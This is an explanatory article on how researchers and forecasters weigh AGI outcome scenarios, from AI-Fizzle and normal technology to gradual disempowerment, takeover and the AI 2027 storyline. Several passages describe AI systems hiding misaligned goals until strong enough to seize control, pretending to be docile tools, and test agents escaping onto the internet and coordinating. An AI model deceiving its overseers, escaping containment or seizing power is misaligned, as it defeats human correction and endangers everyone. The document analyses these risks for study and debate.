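# How researchers and the public weigh competing scenarios for the outcome of artificial general intelligence

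## What an AGI outcome is, and what it means to give it a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Several large AI companies say they aim to build one, and people who study the subject disagree widely about what would follow. Some expect AGI to come late or to disappoint. Others expect familiar economic change, great prosperity, human loss of control over AI systems, or human extinction. Each of these is an outcome scenario, meaning a description of how the world ends up after AGI arrives or fails to arrive.

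Researchers, forecasters and pollsters compare the scenarios by assigning them probabilities. The best known is informally called "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Two people can both say 10% and mean quite different things, because "AGI" and "doom" have no agreed meaning and many people don't state the date or the assumptions behind their number.

### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

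Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Definitions have multiplied since, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample of them. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The paper also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are an odd test of intelligence because they also depend on prices and competitors.

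*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult across a set of cognitive tests. The definition has no economic criterion, and the paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that could take over the economy's work, including physical tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold.

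Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and they ask about feasibility, not adoption. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), set a much lower bar for HLMI, requiring only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. It warns that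 definitions drive much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but it uses both definitions of HLMI itself.

A date for "human-level AI" means little without the exact question. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when HLMI would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of nearly 70 years. It may come purely from framing, or from other differences, such as the questions about particular jobs that came before the one on full automation.

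A forecast can also be ambiguous about which moment it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it in ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity, but software spreads faster than wiring, so the delay may not be as long for AI.

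Superintelligence, a still higher bar, is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. AGI does not by definition lead to superintelligence, and people disagree about how quickly it would. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI. The median answers were 10% and 60%, respectively. A person who thinks superintelligence is the real danger can therefore regard AGI itself as fairly safe, at least for a while.

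### Extinction, disempowerment and disasters that end

The simplest bad outcome is extinction, in which no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Both are forms of existential catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie (2025) describe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* as harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Their examples also include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

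They rank enormous disasters below this if recovery is possible. Their rough threshold for this lower class is harm to about 10% of the world's population, and they compare such disasters to the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The two classes differ in whether the harm is permanent, so the death toll can be a misleading guide to which class an outcome belongs in. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, while an irreversible transfer of power to AI systems would be one even if it involved no bloodshed and everyone afterwards lived in comfort.

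Not everyone accepts that last classification as a use of "doom". In the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant found it unintuitive to call a civilisation doomed when it has lost some larger potential but everyone in it is flourishing. This is partly a dispute about values, and no evidence about AI will settle it, but it does affect the probabilities people give. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. A person who expects AI systems to take over but spare most people will think extinction is much less likely.

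### Probability for an event that happens once

The probability that AGI will arrive, or that a particular outcome will follow, is a degree of belief, a number between 0% and 100% for how strongly a person expects the event. It differs from a frequency, such as the share of houses that catch fire, which an insurer can calculate from many similar cases. There are no such cases for AGI, because it will arrive once or not at all, and whatever follows will also happen only once.

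Such a number can still have a definite meaning. Someone who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% is claiming that, given what she knows, extinction is as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 10 red balls and 90 white ones. If on reflection she thinks drawing the red ball is more likely, her actual probability for extinction is below 10%.

Forecasters can be tested on their calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability should occur. This requires many forecasts, because no single result can prove a forecast of 10% wrong. The test works for elections and AI benchmark scores but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. A good record on other questions is therefore at most indirect evidence that a forecaster's estimate of extinction is reliable. Grey and Segerie therefore treat p(doom)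 as a subjective probability, based on theoretical argument and expert judgement rather than past cases or a standard method of calculation. The individual estimates they list range from 0% to 99.9%.

A median answer of 5% in a survey of researchers means that at least half of them put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% or less, not that 5% of them expect one.

### Conditions, and how to combine them

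Many forecasts about AGI are conditional, meaning they give the probability that one thing happens if another does. The product rule connects these to ordinary forecasts. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, shows why the rule matters. The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year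 was 2050.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on the outcome they gave an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly these two views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. The panel's conditional chance rises to 75% by 2065, which makes 60% overall, so this person would reach an even chance of AGI sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The product rule covers one route to an outcome. The law of total probability adds up all the routes. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 18% if AGI arrives and at 2% if it does not, since weaker systems might do the damage in the wrong hands. His overall figure is

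(50% × 18%) + (50% × 2%) = 9% + 1% = 10%.

His neighbour is 90% sure of AGI and puts the danger at 11% if it arrives and 1% if it does not, which also gives a total of 10%. They agree on the total but on none of the estimates behind it. News about the pace of AI progress could change the first man's total a lot and his neighbour's very little.

### What a figure of 10% leaves open

A p(doom) figure has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, the condition, and what they mean by AGI.

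A commenter under the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that "doom" could mean an AI takeover, human extinction from any cause, extinction through a takeover, or the loss of all value. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the deadline can vary from 5 to 200 years, and that the probability can depend on conditions such as "given AGI" or "given superintelligence". A reader replying to that post gave the example of someone who believes that today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control when it comes. Such a person could have a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

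A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Ana defines AGI as a system that beats the best professionals at nearly all intellectual work. She gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2100. If it arrives by 2040, she sees a 10% chance that AI will have caused human extinction by that year. If it arrives by 2100, she sees a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe by then, split equally between extinction and permanent disempowerment. For simplicity, she assigns zero probability to AI causing either outcome without AGI.

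| Question put to Ana | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2040? | 20% × 10% | 2% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 60% × 15% | 9% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 60% × 30% | 18% |
| If AGI arrives by 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe by then? | her conditional belief | 30% |

Ana's views are the same in every row, yet the last answer is fifteen times the first. That last answer, 30%, also depends on her strict definition of AGI. A questioner might instead count any system that does most office work as well as an average employee, which Ana thinks is 90% likely by 2100. The catastrophes she fears still happen only if the stronger system arrives, so their total probability is still 18%. Her answer under the looser definition would therefore be 18% ÷ 90%, or 20%.

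Real surveys have the same problem, usually with several things changing at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The added word may account for part of the difference, because it prompts people to imagine that nobody intervenes. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, picked from bands instead of typing in a number as the researchers did, and answered more than two years later. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the added word.

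People also blur conditions in everyday language. Calling an outcome "possible" means only that its probability is above zero, and calling it "likely" usually means that its probability is above one half. "The default" is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, so a default outcome can be unlikely overall. Suppose a catastrophe has an 80% chance without such an effort and a 10% chance with one, and the effort is 75% likely. The catastrophe's overall probability is (25% × 80%) + (75% × 10%), or 27.5%. "Inevitable" means that the outcome happens whatever anyone does, so its probability would have to be close to 100% with or without the effort. Some people use "inevitable" more narrowly, for an outcome that is certain once somebody takes a particular step, such as building superintelligence. This narrower use leaves open whether anyone will take that step.

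## The outcomes that have been proposed, and how they are sorted

To divide 100% probability among the outcomes of AGI, people need a list of outcomes. Writers have drawn up several, which differ in length, in how far into the future they extend, and in whether they group outcomes by what machines can do, who is in charge, or how people fare.

### Five worlds from three questions

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak use three questions to distinguish five possible futures. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 named five worlds that correspond to possible answers to open problems in the theory of computation. They give no probabilities because they aim to make people's assumptions explicit.

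In the AI-Fizzle scenario, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI still changes some jobs and raises productivity, but it falls short of expectations. Aaronson and Barak compare this to nuclear power, which once seemed to promise almost limitless energy and decades later has mostly not delivered it. Politics or cost could cause a fizzle. If each gain in reliability takes vastly more data and computation, humans may remain the better choice for most jobs, partly because they use so little energy. A fizzle doesn't rule out AGI, because a machine that could do most intellectual work, but only at ten times a worker's wage, would meet some definitions of AGI and still disappoint. The LessWrong entry for *AI-Fizzle* defines it differently, as futures in which "transformative AI" never arrives and AI changes civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did.

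Aaronson and Barak describe two worlds in which AI doesn't fizzle and civilisation recognisably continues. In Futurama, AI does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool. It proves hard theorems, and people get used to that as they got used to losing to computers at chess. AI sometimes causes harm, mostly through human negligence or malice, but on balance it reduces poverty and widens access to food, healthcare and education. AI-Dystopia starts from similar technology but turns out much worse. Governments and companies watch people far more closely, a tiny elite grows rich while many lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse an order.

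In the other two worlds, AI no longer needs humans to supply its data, hardware or energy, and it improves itself at an ever faster pace. Aaronson and Barak compare these systems to an alien civilisation. In Singularia, the systems are benevolent and give humans unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humans die out. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

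The remaining question, whether the result is good or bad, therefore applies separately to each kind of technology. One reader of the post suggested that people who worry about AI so rarely agree because some are trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, others are trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse, and each group assumes that its own kind of technology is the one that will arrive. Forecasters who answered *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put Futurama narrowly ahead at about 30%.

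### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

The physicist Max Tegmark looks much further ahead in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where a chapter on the next 10,000 years describes twelve "aftermaths". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The table groups them by who is in control.

| Who is in control | Aftermaths | How humans fare |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence, with humans alive | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper | Under the Dictator most people approve of the strict rules. The Protector God makes people happy and hides so well that many doubt it exists. The Zookeeper's humans lament their fate. |
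| A superintelligence, with humans gone | Conquerors, Descendants | Extinct, either by force or by a graceful exit that people accept |
| Humans and superintelligences together | Libertarian Utopia | Peaceful coexistence under property rights |
| Humans who have confined a superintelligence | Enslaved God | Unimaginable wealth, for good or ill depending on the controllers |
| Humans, except that one AI blocks any further superintelligence | Gatekeeper | Plenty of robot helpers, but technology never advances beyond a certain point |
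| Humans, without superintelligence | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion | A guaranteed income, a surveillance state, or a life like that of the Amish |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Extinct through nuclear war or engineered disease |

In these scenarios, human control and wellbeing do not always go together. Under the Benevolent Dictator, people are mostly content but permanently disempowered. In the 1984 scenario, humans keep control of their machines, but most people lose their freedom. In Descendants, no humans survive, but the last ones feel like proud parents. Some people would not much regret that ending; one reader of *Five Worlds of AI*, for example, wrote that he cares whether future beings lead joyous and interesting lives, not whether they are human.

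A newer chart, Globaia's *How It Could Go*, places 26 futures and 8 routes to an AI takeover on the same two axes, human control and human wellbeing. Globaia concludes that most scenarios involve surrendering control. That is true of the scenarios on the chart, but it isn't evidence of how likely that outcome is, because the number of scenarios in a region depends on how finely the author divided it. Tegmark lists five scenarios in which a superintelligence rules and only one in which humans have locked it up, which doesn't imply that the former is five times as likely. One of Aaronson and Barak's readers raised a similar concern about a shorter list, worrying that people who see five worlds and no probabilities will assume 20% for each.

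### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI can be normal in their sense and still matter a great deal. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

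Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), restates the thesis as a causal claim that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, with many steps in between. In an example from Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers invent large language models, a company builds a code editor on top of them, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people come to expect software made just for them. Each step can only happen so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up most of them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after those models came out.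 They therefore expect slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument holds only if the main obstacles to AI's influence lie outside AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them. Their safety argument holds only if people can control powerful AI systems without first perfecting the systems' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is not especially hard. They point out that a person can accept either argument without the other.

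Narayanan and Kapoor also call their thesis so weak that it is almost a tautology. That is fair for the claim that a technology changes society through use, but much less fair for the claim that outside obstacles will constrain even AI systems that design better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still defended the framework, but only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

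Development and deployment are also harder to separate than the thesis requires. In his interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), Yascha Mounk describes a recent security incident at the AI company Hugging Face. AI agents that were taking a test, not serving customers, got out of a closed test environment onto the internet and coordinated with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that any AI with a route to the internet is already in deployment, but then deployment starts inside the laboratory, which leaves less time to prepare for it than their chain of steps suggests.

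*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects are slow at first, it could still be unlike any earlier technology. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams accepts the comparison with earlier revolutions but expects AI to bring change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's in a much shorter time.

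Narayanan and Kapoor do not think people can take a middle position between their view and "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence soon transforms the world. The two views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and if their own account fails, they expect it to fail completely. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures.

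### Broad prosperity, and power in few hands

Futurama and Singularia are both prosperous, but people create that prosperity with better tools in Futurama, while superintelligent machines create it for them in Singularia. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes the utopian end of the literature, where machines find new sources of energy, solve environmental problems and cure diseases, including ageing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that many chief executives of AI companies expect something like this, with a century's worth of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI could bring broad benefits, but disagree that superintelligence will remove the human and organisational bottlenecks.

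Quick prosperity requires AI to do what people want and those bottlenecks to ease. Broad prosperity also requires most people to get a share. This is easy to overlook because today it happens more or less by itself, mainly because people can earn money by doing useful work. If AI does the work instead, they will need some other income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions ownership of capital, government redistribution and a universal basic income as candidates. Providing that income is not a technical problem, and a perfectly obedient AI would not solve it.

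An obedient AI might make things worse, depending on whom it obeys. Avin describes robot armies without compassion and propaganda tailored to every individual, which together could let a ruthless few control the future with no hope of revolution. Tyrants have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse, strike or desert. Kulveit and colleagues add that past regimes relied on their people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens think.

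Lasting concentration of power depends on AI systems that reliably obey their owners, can replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, and stay in few hands despite competition and law. Loss-of-control scenarios instead involve AI systems that don't obey, so research that makes AI follow its operator's instructions lowers the risk of an AI takeover but could raise the risk that people use AI to seize power.

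### Losing control all at once

Most accounts of an AI takeover describe it as abrupt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and several others as proponents of the conventional account, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. In a typical version, an AI system has goals its makers did not intend. It behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough, it acts to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Aaronson and Barak note that on this account there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning.

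An AI takeover requires AI systems to acquire dangerous goals, hide them from their testers, and become much stronger than everyone who might resist. People have argued most about the goals. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected in the comments on *Five Worlds of AI* that the danger does not require a single strange obsession like paperclips. He argued that an AI might have thousands of desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy. If satisfying the other 10% means using up the nearby galaxies, and none of the desires is for happy humans, the result for humans is the same as with the paperclip obsession.

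Barak replied that a thousand insatiable goals are not very different from one. He thinks humanity can't name any goal for which it would use up even the Earth, and that it has slowly learned to conserve other species. He added that an AI would have a selfish reason for restraint, because it could not be sure that humans would never be useful. Another reader answered that a small zoo or a DNA bank would preserve that usefulness without leaving people free to build a rival AI. This is a good answer to Barak's point about usefulness, but it does not address his doubt that AI systems would have insatiable goals.

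People also disagree about which outcome to expect if nobody makes much effort. One reader argued that Paperclipalypse should be much more likely than Singularia, because there are far more ways for a self-improving AI to end up with values unlike ours than with values that overlap with ours. Aaronson answered that this treats a superintelligence as a more or less random draw from all possible ones. The systems that people build, or that develop from those, may be so far from random that the comparison is useless. He concluded only that nobody knows which outcome is more likely.

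According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". The article is itself a complaint that the public lets the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Jerry Kaplan, the AI expert whom Mounk interviewed, has argued that something like AGI may already exist, and he still puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He blames science fiction for the fear, but many real inventions appeared in fiction first, so a fear's origin is weak evidence of whether it is justified.

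### Losing control little by little

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any AI plotting against anyone or any sudden jump in AI ability. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second, which is hard to notice because it has always held, is that these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing.

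The economy shows how this works. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because she earns a wage too. If AI does their jobs and hers, the economy no longer depends on her work, and she has less money to influence what it produces.

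Competition pushes firms in this direction even if nobody wants the outcome. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Students and firms also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the takeover.

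Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if human incomes doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, people's share of it would fall by nine tenths. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich on paper.

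The same process also weakens people's means of objecting to it if they notice it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. This makes protective laws harder to pass, which further increases the companies' wealth. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI faithful to its designer's intentions would not be enough.

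Their argument depends above all on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. The steady labour share is a difficulty for this argument, since it lasted through electrification and the spread of computers. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to decide how to use the results. A person with a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. AI may take over those decisions too, in which case the past century's steady labour share is poor evidence about what comes next. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies another premise, that technological progress continues without interruption. People would still be needed if progress stalled for a long time or a ban on it held.

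The argument for gradual disempowerment does not assume that AI will spread quickly. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give people more time to respond, but it would not prevent disempowerment, because the process could take many decades and still have the same result. Confidence that AI will spread slowly is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a sudden takeover than to doubt gradual disempowerment.

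### Do the categories hold up?

For the probabilities of a set of outcomes to add up to 100%, the outcomes must exclude each other and cover every possibility. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude each other because each matches a mathematical conjecture whose truth is already fixed. Aaronson and Barak say that theirs are different, because the world could end up in a mixture of them or in none, or could move from one to another.

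Aaronson and Barak allow that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people now disagree about whether industrial civilisation has been a success. Aaronson also put the worlds on a continuum, where a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia. Two forecasters with identical expectations could therefore choose different worlds. The longer arguments overlap too. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI oracles making most of a chief executive's big decisions. Narayanan presents this as part of a normal technology's future, but Kulveit and colleagues could present a company run this way as an early case of gradual disempowerment.

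Neither list is complete. The physicist John Preskill asked Aaronson and Barak where the world of cyborgs was, and Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one feels about being a cyborg. Another reader described a superintelligence that keeps humans alive in misery, and a dystopia that benefits no human, such as an automated police state that carries on after its dictator dies. Neither of these scenarios fits the five worlds well, nor does a nuclear war that prevents AGI, which Tegmark includes. But Tegmark has no aftermath in which AI disappoints. A category called "other" would cover the missing cases but add little information. Avin also worries that attention to utopian and dystopian extremes leaves the large space between them unexplored.

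The worlds can also change into one another, so a forecast needs to specify the date it applies to. Paperclipalypse may look exactly like Futurama until the day it starts, if the machines are only pretending to be docile tools. Enslaved God lasts as long as the superintelligence stays confined, and relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. Human extinction is the only one of these outcomes that is certain to be permanent.

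Daniel Paleka made a more basic objection, first under the original post and then on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*. The scheme sorts futures by how they end, and its categories look well separated because it picks one typical example of each ending and those examples are far apart. But two almost identical worlds, differing in a single decision by one person, could end very differently. Paleka concluded that the scheme gives no information anyone could act on.

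He is right about the split between good and bad. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have much the same technology, and their names don't show which decision separates them. The other two questions are more useful because they are partly about causes. Researchers can check now whether the cost of AI is rising faster than its usefulness, and whether AI systems still depend on people for data and hardware. The answers also affect which policies make sense. Aaronson and Barak think that regulation hardly matters in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, they would use antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from concentrating. Open access to the technology would help there but could be fatal in Paperclipalypse. If Paperclipalypse is near, they doubt that anything short of a worldwide halt enforced by military means would work.

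If one decision can separate a good ending from a bad one, neither is inevitable, so the closeness of the two worlds is also no reason for despair. But it does mean that nobody should be very confident about which ending will happen, even if they understand the technology well.

The table below lists people who expect each outcome or at least take it seriously, so a person listed under an outcome may not think it is likely. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with survival being far more likely than extinction, and Kulveit and colleagues claim that the risk is substantial but don't claim that its probability is above one half.

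| Outcome | Who expects it or takes it seriously | The assumption on which it most depends |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints (AI-Fizzle) | Some readers who commented on Aaronson and Barak's post | AI's costs grow faster than its usefulness, or politics stops it |
| Large but slow change, as with electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor | Obstacles outside AI systems hold, even against self-improving AI |
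| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but faster | Williams | AI spreads through society much faster than earlier technologies did |
| Rapid, broad prosperity | Many AI chief executives, according to Kapoor and colleagues, at least for the rapid part | AI does what people want, bottlenecks give way, and most people get a share |
| Power in few hands (AI-Dystopia) | Some of Aaronson and Barak's readers; Avin describes it as a common dystopian vision | AI obeys its owners and replaces the people who could have refused orders |
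| Sudden loss of control, possibly extinction | Yudkowsky; Hubinger, at more than 10% within a decade; Hinton, who finds that figure reasonable | AI systems acquire dangerous goals and become too strong to stop before anyone notices |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people in nearly every role, and people find no other source of influence |

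## Detailed storylines, and why a plausible story is not a probable one

A label such as "sudden loss of control" leaves out how the world would get there. A storyline describes the path to one outcome in a detailed, dated narrative. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example, published that April by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that many people talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like.

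### Trends up to 2026, judgement after that

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

"AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores through 2025 and 2026. A fictional company called OpenBrain spends late 2025 building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and it concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. China's government starts merging its companies' AI research in mid-2026. By the end of that year, the stock market has risen 30%, junior programmers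 are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Over the rest of 2027, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much less well grounded after the end of 2026, when the most consequential part of the story takes place, because in 2027 AI begins to change the trends they were extending. They thought that year's events could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. A supplement, AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, acknowledges that there is too little evidence to forecast this period without intuitive judgement.

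The story branches late in 2027, when OpenBrain has reason to suspect that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. An oversight committee must decide whether to keep going. In the "race" ending, it decides to continue. American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other, robots take over the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian news article, says the motive is to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts. Humans survive, but a small group controls superintelligence. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's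 text, described a world of this kind as "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, by asking what would happen next. It then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point, so having two endings doesn't mean each has a 50% chance. The team found the slowdown ending harder to write because the situation at the branch was already so bad. *AI 202X*, a LessWrong post about the scenario, quotes the team's view that this ending makes "optimistic" assumptions about how easily people could align AI.

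### The most likely year is not an even chance

In its web edition, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls its story "one of many possible futures". In a note added in November 2025, the team explains that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Their median years, by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later. Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected AGI in 2027.

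A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can easily differ from her median year. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives AGI only a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Her median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

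When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly. That figure covers only speed. The full story also includes China stealing the leading American model, an arms race, and much else, so the chance of it all happening at that speed must be less than 20%.

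In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old modal year with new medians or with the output of a new model. But the medians had also moved later, to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that improvements to the model delayed its forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because the team changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Much of the delay therefore came from changes to the model rather than evidence of slower AI progress.

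### Two-thirds of the predicted pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, based on the measurable predictions. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

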